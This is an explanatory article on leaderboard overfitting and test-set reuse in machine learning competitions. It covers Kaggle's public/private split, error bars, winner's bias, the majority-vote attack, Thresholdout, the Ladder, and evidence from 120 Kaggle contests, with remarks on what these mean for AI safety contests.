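# Leaderboard overfitting and test-set reuse in machine learning competitions: the evidence and what it means for AI safety contests

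## What is leaderboard overfitting, and how do competitions guard against it?

In a machine learning competition, many people build models for the same task, and an organiser ranks the models on a leaderboard by their scores on the same test data. Leaderboard overfitting happens when entrants use these scores to adjust their models to the particular examples in the test data, so that scores rise but performance on new examples does not. To guard against this, organisers usually hold back part of the test data and reveal the scores on it only after the contest closes.

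Some contests now rank methods for AI safety, such as ways of finding a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A misleading score in these contests does more harm than just giving the prize to the wrong entrant, because someone may later rely on the winning method to catch a tampered model. Safety test sets are also often small, so luck has more effect on the top score.

### How a contest scores its entrants

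The organiser starts with a collection of labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the object in each. Entrants receive some of the examples with their labels, called the training data, and fit their models to them. The organiser withholds the labels of other examples, called the test set or holdout, and uses them to mark the models' answers. A model can memorise its training data and answer every training example correctly, but still do badly on other examples. This is ordinary overfitting, and it shows up immediately in the model's score on the test set.

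A model's population accuracy is the accuracy it would have on unlimited fresh data from the same source. Nobody can measure this directly, so competitions use the test score to estimate it. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that for this estimate to be fair, the model must be independent of the test set. A single submission meets this condition. But teams use each score to decide which ideas to keep before they submit again, so from the second submission on, the model carries a little information about the test labels, even though nobody on the team has seen them. The score can then keep rising without any improvement in population accuracy. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and they call the amount it adds to the score the adaptivity gap.

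Kaggle, which was founded in 2010 and had more than 13 million registered users in 2023 (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*), designed its contests with this problem in mind. As Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Kaggle divides the test set into a public and a private part. It shuffles the two together and gives entrants all the inputs without labels. Entrants submit predictions for every item and should not know which part an item belongs to. Kaggle scores both parts of each submission but shows only the public score, which sets the public leaderboard. After the deadline it releases the private scores, and the private leaderboard decides who wins.

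Competitors cannot tune a model to private scores they have not seen. The split also lets researchers estimate a model's adaptivity gap by subtracting its private score from its public score, provided the two parts are random draws from one pool. Roelofs and colleagues applied this method to 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Organisers also limit submissions. Kaggle caps the number allowed each day, and before the deadline each competitor chooses a few entries for final scoring, usually two, according to Banachewicz and Massaron's *The Kaggle Book*. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a typical contest, hosted on Kaggle by the European Space Agency, in which entrants had to reconstruct hidden triggers. The public score used 33% of the test triggers and the private score used the other 67%. Entrants could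 make three submissions a day and choose up to two final entries. The daily cap limits how fast teams can learn about the test set from their scores. The cap on final entries stops a team from entering a hundred variants and keeping whichever gets the best private score by luck.

Some competitions use stricter formats. In a two-stage competition, the organiser releases the final data only after the first stage ends, which leaves entrants little time and few submissions to find patterns in it. In a code competition, entrants must submit from a notebook on Kaggle's platform and cannot upload a file of predictions. The organisers of the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a contest about understanding how models work internally, planned to run entries on their own servers without an internet connection, limit submissions, and check compliance after the deadline.

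DrivenData, another competition platform, also ranks entrants on a private part of the test data by default. In the forum thread *Leaderboard result*, one entrant objected that a team with at most ten submissions could hardly have overfitted. The objection is reasonable as far as adaptation goes, but the entrant overlooked luck, which can reorder a public leaderboard without any tuning.

Submission caps are also hard to enforce. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reports that the organisers saw signs that competitors had registered several accounts to get round the limit, but could not prove it and took no action. Hidden labels do not prevent overfitting either if competitors keep receiving scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles, never released its 100 private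 evaluation tasks but had reported roughly 10,000 scores on them by 2024. The ARC Prize organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports one entrant's public and private scores from a Kaggle contest. A reference model that the entrant tried had the best public score of the group, 0.856, but scored only 0.832 on the private part. Another of the entrant's models ranked in the middle on public score but scored 0.860 on the private part. Anyone choosing final entries by public score would have left out the better model. Competitors in the same contest also discussed a default guess for one kind of puzzle that raised the public score and lowered the private one, which is a small example of adaptive overfitting. The reference model's 2.4-point gap is harder to interpret, since chance could also produce a gap of that size.

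### Where a drop in score comes from

The problem gets harder when the second test set is not a random half of the first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for well-known image collections by repeating the original procedures, and saw accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, fall by 11 to 14 points. To sort out the possible causes they split the difference between an old and a new score into three parts. They wrote it in error rates; in accuracies, which only reverses the signs, it reads:

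old score − new score = (old score − old population accuracy) + (old population accuracy − new population accuracy) + (new population accuracy − new score)

The first bracketed term is the adaptivity gap. The second is the distribution gap, which arises because the two test sets come from slightly different sources, one of which is harder for the model. The third is sampling error, the chance difference between a score and population accuracy that arises because the new test set is finite.

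In an invented example, a model scores 90% on the old test set and 80% on the new one. If its population accuracy is 88% on the old source and 81% on the new, then adaptation accounts for 2 points of the drop, the change of source for 7, and bad luck on the new items for 1. But only the two test scores are observable, and they would also fit a population accuracy of 82% on the old source, in which case adaptation would account for 8 of the 10 points. The gap between the old test score and the old population accuracy may also include some luck, since the old test set may have been easy for this model by chance.

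One model's drop in score therefore cannot show whether adaptation or the distribution gap caused it. Recht and colleagues compared many models of different ages. They assumed that later models had been tuned more on the old test set and would show larger drops if adaptation were the cause. They concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause. Kaggle's design avoids most of this difficulty because splitting the test data at random makes the distribution gap zero. If the organiser did not split at random, the public and private scores can differ for reasons unrelated to reuse.

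The middle bracket comes from distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data first used to test a model and the data it is used on later. This shift is not a fault in the first test. A model's true accuracy can be 90% on photographs from one year and 80% on photographs from another.

Contamination is a separate problem, in which the test examples or their answers are in the model's training data, so the model may recall what it should have worked out. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that hiding the test set, the obvious defence, blocks only the most direct of five routes. In their example, a private set of clinical genomics questions never leaked, but the questions were written from published case reports, which are on the web and hence in the training data. Training data can also include the later outcome of an event that the model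 is supposed to forecast, or so many problems of the same pattern that the model answers by template. The fifth route occurs during the test, when a model with web or file access looks up the answer.

Contamination and adaptive overfitting both inflate scores, and people often confuse them, but they need different remedies. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that adaptive overfitting can arise even with a hidden test set and clean training data, because a model can be fitted to the test set through the scores alone. Fresh items from the same source will reveal adaptive overfitting, but they may not reveal contamination in the genomics example, where the next batch of questions would come from case reports that the model has also read.

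### How much of a score is chance

Before blaming any of these causes, one should ask how far a score would move by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. If a model's accuracy is p and the test set has n independent items, each marked right or wrong, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of population accuracy. For a model with a population accuracy of 80%:

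| Items in the test set | Standard error | 95% interval | Expected best of 40 equal entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points | 88 to 89% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points | about 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | ±0.8 points | about 81% |

Testing on a hundred times as many items makes a score only ten times as precise. On 100 items, two equally good models could easily score 86% and 76%.

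The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions together. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of independent items, DROP gives roughly the same precision as 1,000 independent questions. This is its effective test-set size, which the formula should use instead of 9,622.

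Comparisons between entries are somewhat more precise than the table suggests. All entrants answer the same questions, so a hard batch lowers everyone's scores. Miller recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each question, which removes the variation they share.

### Winner's bias

The last column of the table concerns a different effect. Suppose 40 teams each submit one entry to a contest, every entry has a population accuracy of exactly 80%, and their errors are independent. On a 100-item test, each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the highest of the 40 scores is on average a little over two standard errors above 80%. The winner is therefore expected to score 88 or 89%, but the same entry would most likely score about 80% on fresh items.

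The eight-point fall is due to winner's bias. The organiser picked the highest of 40 noisy scores, and the highest is usually inflated by luck. The fall could be mistaken for overfitting, but nobody in this contest adapted to the test set. With 10,000 test items, the bias shrinks to about one point.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, illustrate leaderboard overfitting with programs that guess coin flips. One program guessing 20 fair flips has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. Among 1,000 such programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%, and a careless organiser would conclude that it could predict coin flips. They also calculate that with 1,000 entries, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and 3,000 test items, the top score is expected to be 91.7%. A new entry with a true accuracy of about 91.1% is better than all of them but has only about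 a one in ten chance of reaching that score.

Real entries resemble one another, which makes the top score less inflated. When Møllersen and Holsbø gave the 1,000 entries correlated errors, at a level based on the similarity of ImageNet models, the expected top score fell from 91.7% to 91.4%. Inflation is worse when positives are rare. In another simulation, only 51 of the 3,000 items were positives, as in a skin cancer contest, and the score was the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative. The true score was 0.90 for every entry, but the expected best was 0.956. Having so few positives made the scores imprecise, even with 2,949 negatives. A contest to detect rare misbehaviour in AI systems would have the same problem.

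The top score on a private leaderboard still has winner's bias, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. But private scoring removes the effect of luck that entrants have already selected for on the public part of the test set, and this effect is usually large. A team that tries 40 small changes and keeps those that raise its public score is selecting partly for luck, which is also winner's bias. When the team bases its next round of changes on the ones it kept, winner's bias becomes adaptive overfitting.

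*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) follows this process within a single entry to a contest with a test set of 103 ultrasound frames. The entrant could measure each correction's effect on the public score to five decimal places. But the noise in those effects was around 0.005 to 0.008, so a public gain of 0.003 had only a 60 to 70% chance of reflecting a real improvement. Only gains above about 0.01 tended to carry over to the private part of the test set.

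## How far can repeated submissions inflate a score, and which scoring rules limit it?

An entrant who keeps every change that slightly raises the public score will keep some that helped only by chance, along with real improvements. There are theoretical limits on how much these chance gains can inflate the score, and they depend heavily on whether the entrant chose all the models before seeing any scores or used earlier scores to build later models.

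### Models chosen in advance

Suppose that k models already exist when the organiser draws n test items at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, the chance that one model's test score misses its population accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k models misses by that much is at most k times as large:

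chance of a miss larger than ε ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from this bound. At a 5% risk that any score is off by more than ε, ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)) for k models and n test items. With 10,000 test items, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for 100 models and 3.0 for a million. Scoring a million models as precisely as 100 takes only about twice as many test items.

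The error is of order √(log k / n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring method can guarantee an error of smaller order for the best of k models, even when the entrant fixed all of them in advance, so some winner's bias is unavoidable.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, call the assumption behind the bound unrealistic because both people and automated search programs choose models based on earlier results. The bound multiplies the chance that one model's score is far off by the number of models whose scores could be. If a later submission depends on earlier scores, that number has to include every model the entrant might have built under every possible sequence of scores. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so k scores have up to (n + 1)^k possible sequences. Replacing k with that number inside the logarithm raises the error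 bound to order √(k log n / n).

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses a general version of this argument. If all the feedback so far fits in b bits, it can lead to at most 2^b different next steps. The risk of a misleading result then grows by a factor of at most 2^b, so an organiser can protect the test set by releasing fewer bits.

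Blum and Hardt described an entrant who reaches an inflation of order √(k/n), which shows that the upper limit from this kind of counting is not far above what an entrant can achieve.

### The majority-vote attack

The attack works on a task with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%. The entrant needs no model and never looks at the data:

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note the score of each.
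2. If a list scored below 50%, flip all its answers, which lifts it above 50%.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the k lists now give, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists. Flipping them makes use of every score and keeps the arithmetic simple.

If a right answer counts as +1 and a wrong answer as −1, the total for a random list of n answers averages zero and has a standard deviation of √n. After the flips, every total is positive or zero, and the average is √(2/π) · √n, or about 0.8√n. This gives each list an average edge of about 0.8/√n per item, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 54% on a 100-item test and to 50.4% on a 10,000-item test.

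The vote then adds up these edges. On any one item, the answers of the k lists sum to 0.8k/√n on average, with a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is right when the sum is positive. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the expected score:

score on the test set ≈ Φ(0.8 · √(k/n))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. When k is much smaller than n, the inflation is about 0.3 · √(k/n). The table compares the attack with submitting the same random lists and keeping the best one.

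| Items in the test set | Best of 100 lists | Majority of 100 lists | Best of 1,000 lists | Majority of 1,000 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 79% | 66% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 60% | 55% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 53% | 52% | 60% |

The population accuracy is 50% for every score in the table. The scores gave information only about the labels of the scored items, so the majority vote still has a 50% chance of being right on a new item. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, using 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard. The attack's public score rose well above its accuracy on the other 8,000, which stayed close to 50%.

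Only the last submission in this attack is adaptive. The entrant could have written all the random lists before the contest opened, and needs to look back at their scores only once to inflate the final score. An organiser therefore can't assume the scores are sound just because nobody made a long series of adjustments.

A careful analyst can inflate a score by accident, even without submitting random answers. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes. All the attributes were random noise and the labels were coin flips. The analyst measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label, and kept an attribute only if the correlation had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a minimum size in both. The final classifier took a vote across the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest training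 correlations. It scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout score was inflated because the analyst used the same holdout data to select attributes and to grade the final classifier. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have fixed this.

Tasks with more possible answers are harder to exploit. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that with m classes, k submissions and n test items, the worst-case inflation is at most of the order of √(k/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 submissions on 10,000 items, √(k/n) is 10 points, but with 100 classes both terms in the bound are 1 point. A contest that asks whether a model contains a hidden trigger has only two classes, so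 it doesn't benefit from this reduction.

### Rounding, caps and private scores

A score release rule determines what a competitor learns after each submission. Blum and Hardt describe Kaggle's rule as reporting the full public score, rounded to about five decimal places.

Rounding scores to five decimal places does almost nothing to stop the majority-vote attack. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works if every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of test items, and five decimal places are finer than that for any test set of up to ten billion items. With 4,000 items, an organiser would have to round to steps coarser than 1.6 percentage points before the proof no longer applied, and steps that coarse would also hide many real improvements.

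Submission caps help, but inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so cutting submissions to a quarter only halves it. The European Space Agency's contest allowed three submissions a day, which adds up to 270 over 90 days. On a public test set of 3,600 items with two classes, 270 random lists would raise a majority vote's score to about 59%.

Kaggle's real protection is the private leaderboard. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard*, likewise recommends ranking contestants only on test examples that never contributed to a reported score. But Blum and Hardt point out that this doesn't make the public leaderboard more accurate. A benchmark that stays open for years also has no deadline at which to reveal private scores. For these cases, theorists looked for rules for reporting scores that keep a reused test set trustworthy.

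### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed to let analysts query the holdout only through a program that releases as little about it as possible. Their main version, Thresholdout, compares a model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout. The organiser chooses a threshold T, for example 0.04, a noise level, and a budget B. For each model the program then does the following:

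1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the gap between training accuracy and holdout accuracy, and compares the gap with T plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the model has overfitted the training set. The program returns the holdout accuracy plus fresh noise, redraws part of the noise on the threshold, and reduces B by one.

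The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. With the noise added, replacing any single holdout example barely changes the probability of each answer the program could give. An analyst who cannot detect the effect of individual examples cannot fit a model to them. The threshold also needs noise, because whether a model passes or fails the comparison reveals something about the holdout.

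For k models, Dwork and colleagues prove that with high probability every answer lies within τ of the population accuracy until the budget runs out, provided that n is at least of the order of

(log k / τ²) · √B

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. The term log k / τ² is what k models chosen in advance would need anyway, so adaptivity costs a factor of √B. If the analyst rarely overfits the training set, B can be small, and the number of models can be exponential in n. If every model overfits, B has to equal k, and the required n grows as √k. Hardt puts this the other way round: the number of times one can use the holdout grows roughly as the square of its size. When the organiser releases exact scores, the majority vote ruins a test set after a number of submissions proportional to n. Noise raises the limit to the order of n², or from the order of a thousand to the order of a million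 for a holdout of 1,000 examples.

The theorem's constants are too large for practical use. For 100 models, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, it requires a holdout of about 1.4 million examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use. In their own simulation they used less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still stopped the overfitting on the coin-flip labels with 10,000 holdout examples. However, the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points, because it returned the training accuracy whenever the gap between training and holdout accuracy was below 0.04. In a second simulation, they gave 20 of the 10,000 attributes a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier despite the noise.

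The rule also suits some models better than others. A model that has memorised its training data will show a large gap every time, so each submission will use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can replace training accuracy in the comparison. A team could set aside some of its own labelled data and submit the model's accuracy on that data instead.

### What no rule can do

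Thresholdout's limit of about n² is close to the best that any practical rule that answers every question can guarantee. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) studied programs that hold n examples and answer questions of the form "what fraction of the population has this property?", which include questions about a model's accuracy. They proved that no computationally efficient program can stay accurate for more than about n³ questions if each question may depend on earlier answers. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, reporting the fractions in the sample stays accurate for almost exponentially many questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit from n³ to about n², which matches what adding noise to the answers can achieve.

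Both proofs construct an analyst who works out which examples are in the program's hidden sample. They use a technique that publishers can use against piracy. A publisher gives each customer a copy of a film with its own pattern of marks, designed so that even if several customers blend their copies, the result still identifies one of those customers. In the proofs, the hidden examples correspond to the customers who blend their copies, and the program's answers correspond to the blended copy. In Hardt and Ullman's version, each round of about n² questions exposes one example, which the analyst leaves out of later questions. After almost n rounds, the analyst knows nearly the whole sample and can easily ask a question for which the sample is unrepresentative. Steinke and Ullman use marks that adapt to earlier answers, and these expose the whole sample in about n² questions altogether.

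The program could defeat this analyst by studying how the questions treat examples outside its sample, so the proofs use encryption to hide that information. The result therefore covers only efficient programs and assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. If each example has on the order of n² features, Steinke and Ullman's limit applies even to programs with unlimited computing power.

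These results describe the worst case. The analyst in the proofs knows the population exactly and wants only to make the program fail, whereas a competitor with that knowledge would not need the test set. The results rule out a guarantee against every possible entrant, but they do not predict what ordinary entrants will do.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt got round the limit by promising less. A leaderboard does not need an accurate score for every submission, because its purpose is to show how good the best submission is. They therefore required only that the displayed score stay close to the population accuracy of the best model so far. Their rule, the Ladder, works like this:

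1. The organiser picks a step size η, for example 1 point.
2. The organiser computes the test score of each new submission without showing it.
3. If the score beats the displayed score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. If not, the displayed score stays where it is, and the entrant learns nothing further.

The guarantee follows from counting histories again. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. The whole history can be recorded by listing the submissions at which the score rose and the new value each time. This list takes about (1/η) · log(k/η) bits, so its length grows only logarithmically with k. Using this count in the bound for models chosen in advance gives an error from luck of order √(log k / (ηn)), ignoring smaller logarithmic terms. The step size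 adds an error of η, because the display ignores smaller gains.

A smaller step η reports scores more precisely but reveals more about the test set. The two errors balance when η is about (log k / n)^(1/3), which is also the order of the total error. Blum and Hardt's exact statement uses log(kn) instead of log k. With exact scores, going from 1,000 to a million submissions could multiply the inflation by about 30, but under the Ladder it makes little difference to the guarantee. The error bound shrinks slowly as n grows, so the guarantee is weak on small test sets.

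The Ladder's error bound is still larger than the unavoidable error, which is of order √(log k / n). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrowed the gap with a modified rule whose error shrinks as n^(−2/5), apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 4.6 points for the original Ladder and 2.5 points for the modified rule, and the unavoidable error is 1 point. Hardt showed that any further improvement would also mean progress on the general problem of answering adaptive questions, on which researchers had been stuck for years.

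An organiser may not know which η to choose, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new submission with the current best on each test item, and shows the new score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference. This standard error is often small for similar models, so the required step is small too. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because its usual justification assumes that the entrant has not adapted to the data.

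They tried this version against the majority vote on 4,000 public labels. To give the attack a better chance, they let the entrant combine only the lists that had raised the displayed score. The displayed score still stayed within the range that luck alone would produce for the best of k random lists. Among 1,000 random lists, only about seven on average beat all the lists before them, so the entrant has a handful of votes to combine, compared with a thousand if exact scores were shown.

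A second test used real submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The test set had 3,600 public items and 8,400 private ones. Blum and Hardt recomputed both leaderboards under the Ladder. The sixth and eighth entries in the private top ten swapped places, and three neighbouring entries in the public top ten changed order. None of these differences was statistically significant. The Ladder therefore did no harm to the rankings, but the contest had shown too little overfitting to test whether the Ladder would have prevented it. Blum and Hardt also compared the leading public entry with the next nine on the private data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader, so the fine ordering that the Ladder conceals was mostly noise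 in this contest.

A drawback of the Ladder is that a team sees the same unchanged score whether its change helps a little or hurts a lot. A team can also get extra feedback by registering several accounts if each has its own Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that attaches one Ladder to each rank on the leaderboard, so that it no longer matters which account made a submission.

### Several criteria at once

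The Ladder protects a test set because records are rare. Blum and Hardt thought that researchers who react only to clear improvements might be following the same rule unintentionally. Allouah and Duchi examined leaderboards that score models on several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, safety and cost, and let users choose how to weight them. Each weighting produces a separate ranking, and a model that sets no record in one ranking may set one in another.

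They give a small example with two criteria, where lower numbers are better. Three models arrive in turn with losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, the second model improves on the first, from 0.5 to 0.4. For a user who cares only about the second criterion, the third model improves on the second, from 0.4 to 0.1. Each submission therefore sets a clear record for some user. With d criteria, the number of models that can set clear records in succession grows exponentially with d, and each record releases information about the test set.

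Allouah and Duchi worked out how large a test set must be to track the best score under every weighting of the criteria to a fixed accuracy. If the number of criteria stays fixed, the required test set size n grows only as log k, where k is the number of submissions, as it does for the Ladder. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required n grows as √k. Answering every adaptive question accurately requires the same growth, which the Ladder was meant to avoid. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, although the theorem does not specify the constants.

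Releasing less information does not necessarily help, because the √k factor remains even if the leaderboard shows no scores and only names an approximately best model for each weighting. An entrant can submit one model whose quality depends on the unknown quantity and another of known quality, see which wins, and repeat the comparison to narrow down the unknown value.

Restricting the weightings is more promising. If users can rank models by any single criterion but cannot mix criteria, the penalty reaches √k only when the number of criteria is of order k, rather than log k. Allouah and Duchi also extended the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder adds noise and publishes a model's results only if they clearly improve the best score under some permitted weighting. It comes close to the theoretical limits but cannot remove the penalty for having many rankings.

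To see whether this matters on real test data, they attacked stored results from four language model benchmarks: two from HELM, a suite of standardised tests, plus LiveBench, which regularly refreshes its questions, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. For each benchmark they picked two language models with different strengths. Each submission was a "router", a random rule that chose which of the two models answered each prompt. Scoring the routers took almost no computation because the benchmarks had already published both models' scores on every item. Finally, they combined the promising routers by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

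The attacker worked under two release rules. With single-score feedback, the leaderboard revealed a router's overall score only when that score set a new record. With multi-criteria feedback, the leaderboard revealed a router's scores on all the tasks unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on one. Allouah and Duchi split the items at random into a reused part, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out part. They counted a false winner whenever the final router ranked first against the genuine models on the reused part but not on the held-out part. The table gives the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner.

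| Benchmark | Reused items | False winners, multi-criteria feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | 95% | 49% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out items in any trial. With a single score, the attack did best on the smallest reused set and almost always failed on the largest. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence for a trend because the four benchmarks differ in many other ways. With multi-criteria feedback, the attack nearly always succeeded, even on the largest set.

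The 49% average for a single score should not count against the Ladder itself, because this feedback had no minimum step, so any new record released a score. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with multi-criteria feedback. Larger steps reduced it further, but risked hiding real improvements.

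The attack also used far more submissions than any contestant would make, with 2,048 on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. At three a day, 32,768 submissions would take a team about 30 years. Submission caps protect less than this suggests, because with multi-criteria feedback the false-winner rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The more important difference is that real developers do not submit thousands of random routers to exploit a leaderboard. Allouah and Duchi say that their attacks establish a vulnerability and leave open how often ordinary model development encounters it. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided the design of later models and checking whether the gains hold up on fresh test items.

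## What do Kaggle's public and private leaderboards show?

Roelofs and colleagues used Kaggle's records to measure how far public scores rose above private scores under ordinary competition conditions. Kaggle competitors mostly submit real models and know that a hidden score will decide the prizes, whereas the worst cases in the theory involve someone who submits random answers or selects among thousands of attributes that are pure noise.

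### Why the private score works as a yardstick

Kaggle had hosted 1,461 competitions at the time of the study, and it publishes their submission records in a dataset called Meta Kaggle. Roelofs and colleagues looked only at classification contests, in which a model sorts items into categories. They kept a contest if it had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and if at least ten contests used the same scoring metric. This left 120 contests with five metrics:

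| Metric | What it rewards | Contests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling items correctly | 34 |
| AUC | Ranking positive items above negative ones | 40 |
| MAP@K | Putting right answers near the top of a list of K guesses | 17 |
| Log loss | Giving the right answer a high probability | 15 |
| Multiclass log loss | The same, with more than two possible answers | 14 |

Competitors couldn't see private scores until the competition ended, so the private score estimates population accuracy, and the public score minus the private score estimates the adaptivity gap.

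The gap between public and private scores measures overfitting to the public leaderboard only if the split is random and competitors did not also fit their models to the private items. In most of these contests, competitors had the unlabelled inputs for both the public and private parts of the test set, so a team could have tuned a model to the private inputs without seeing any private scores. Roelofs and colleagues assumed that such tuning was rare or made little difference. If it was common, it would have raised the private scores too and hidden part of the gap.

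### All submissions, then the top tenth

Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy, and used the four with the most submissions as examples. The last column below gives the bound for models chosen in advance. If nobody had adapted their models to the public scores, there would be a 5% risk of any public score being off by more than this bound.

| Contest | Submissions | Public items | Private items | Bound without adaptation |
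|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we predict voting outcomes? | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | 0.5 points |
| Allstate Purchase Prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | 1.1 points |
| TensorFlow Speech Recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | 4.7 points |
| Cdiscount Image Classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | 0.3 points |

They first plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In all four contests the two rose together, and the points stayed close to the diagonal where the scores are equal. The points in one contest were more scattered, but about equally on both sides of the diagonal. If competitors had mostly been fitting the public test set, later submissions would have gained public accuracy while their private accuracy stalled.

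The pattern was the same in 33 of the 34 accuracy contests. The exception was TAU Robot Surface Detection, whose organisers confirmed that the way they had divided the test set meant the public and private parts were not random draws from one pool.

Overfitting among the top entries might not be visible in a plot of all submissions. Entries with the highest public scores are the most likely to have adapted to the public test set, and they are also the ones people will want to use. Roelofs and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy. Public and private scores still agreed closely in the voting and Cdiscount contests. In the speech contest, the top entries scored about a percentage point higher on the private test set, which is the reverse of overfitting. The public scores overstated the private ones only in the Allstate contest, again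 by about a point, on accuracies of around 55%.

### Why the p-values look worse than the gaps

A one-point gap may be trivial in practice and still be far too large to be luck. To check, Roelofs and colleagues compared each submission with a null model, a simple description of what would happen without overfitting. It works as follows:

1. Count the submission's mistakes on the whole test set, public and private parts together.
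2. Divide the items at random into two parts of the same sizes as the real ones.
3. Work out how often the accuracies on the two parts would differ by at least as much as they did in the contest. This probability is the p-value.

For a submission with accuracy p, the gap under this model has a standard deviation of about

√(p(1 − p) · (1/public items + 1/private items))

In the Allstate contest, the standard deviation is 0.24 points, so a one-point gap is about four standard deviations. Fewer than one random split in 10,000 would produce a gap that large. The speech contest has a much smaller public part, so its standard deviation is between 0.5 and 0.9 points for any accuracy from 50% to 90%, and a one-point gap would not be unusual.

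If nobody had overfitted and all submissions were independent, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below 0.05. Roelofs and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the voting contest. They also found it in the speech and Cdiscount contests when they counted only each team's first submission. The other results from the four contests mostly showed too many small p-values. The excess was largest among the top 10% of submissions, smaller among all submissions, and smallest among first submissions. Adaptation would produce this order, because a team's first submission cannot have used any earlier score.

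Some of this gap would appear even without adaptation, because choosing the top 10% by public accuracy also selects entries that were lucky on the public items. In the Allstate contest, the public score has a standard error of 0.2 points, and the luckiest tenth of many independent scores are on average about 1.75 standard errors too high. Such luck could therefore explain at most 0.4 points of the one-point gap.

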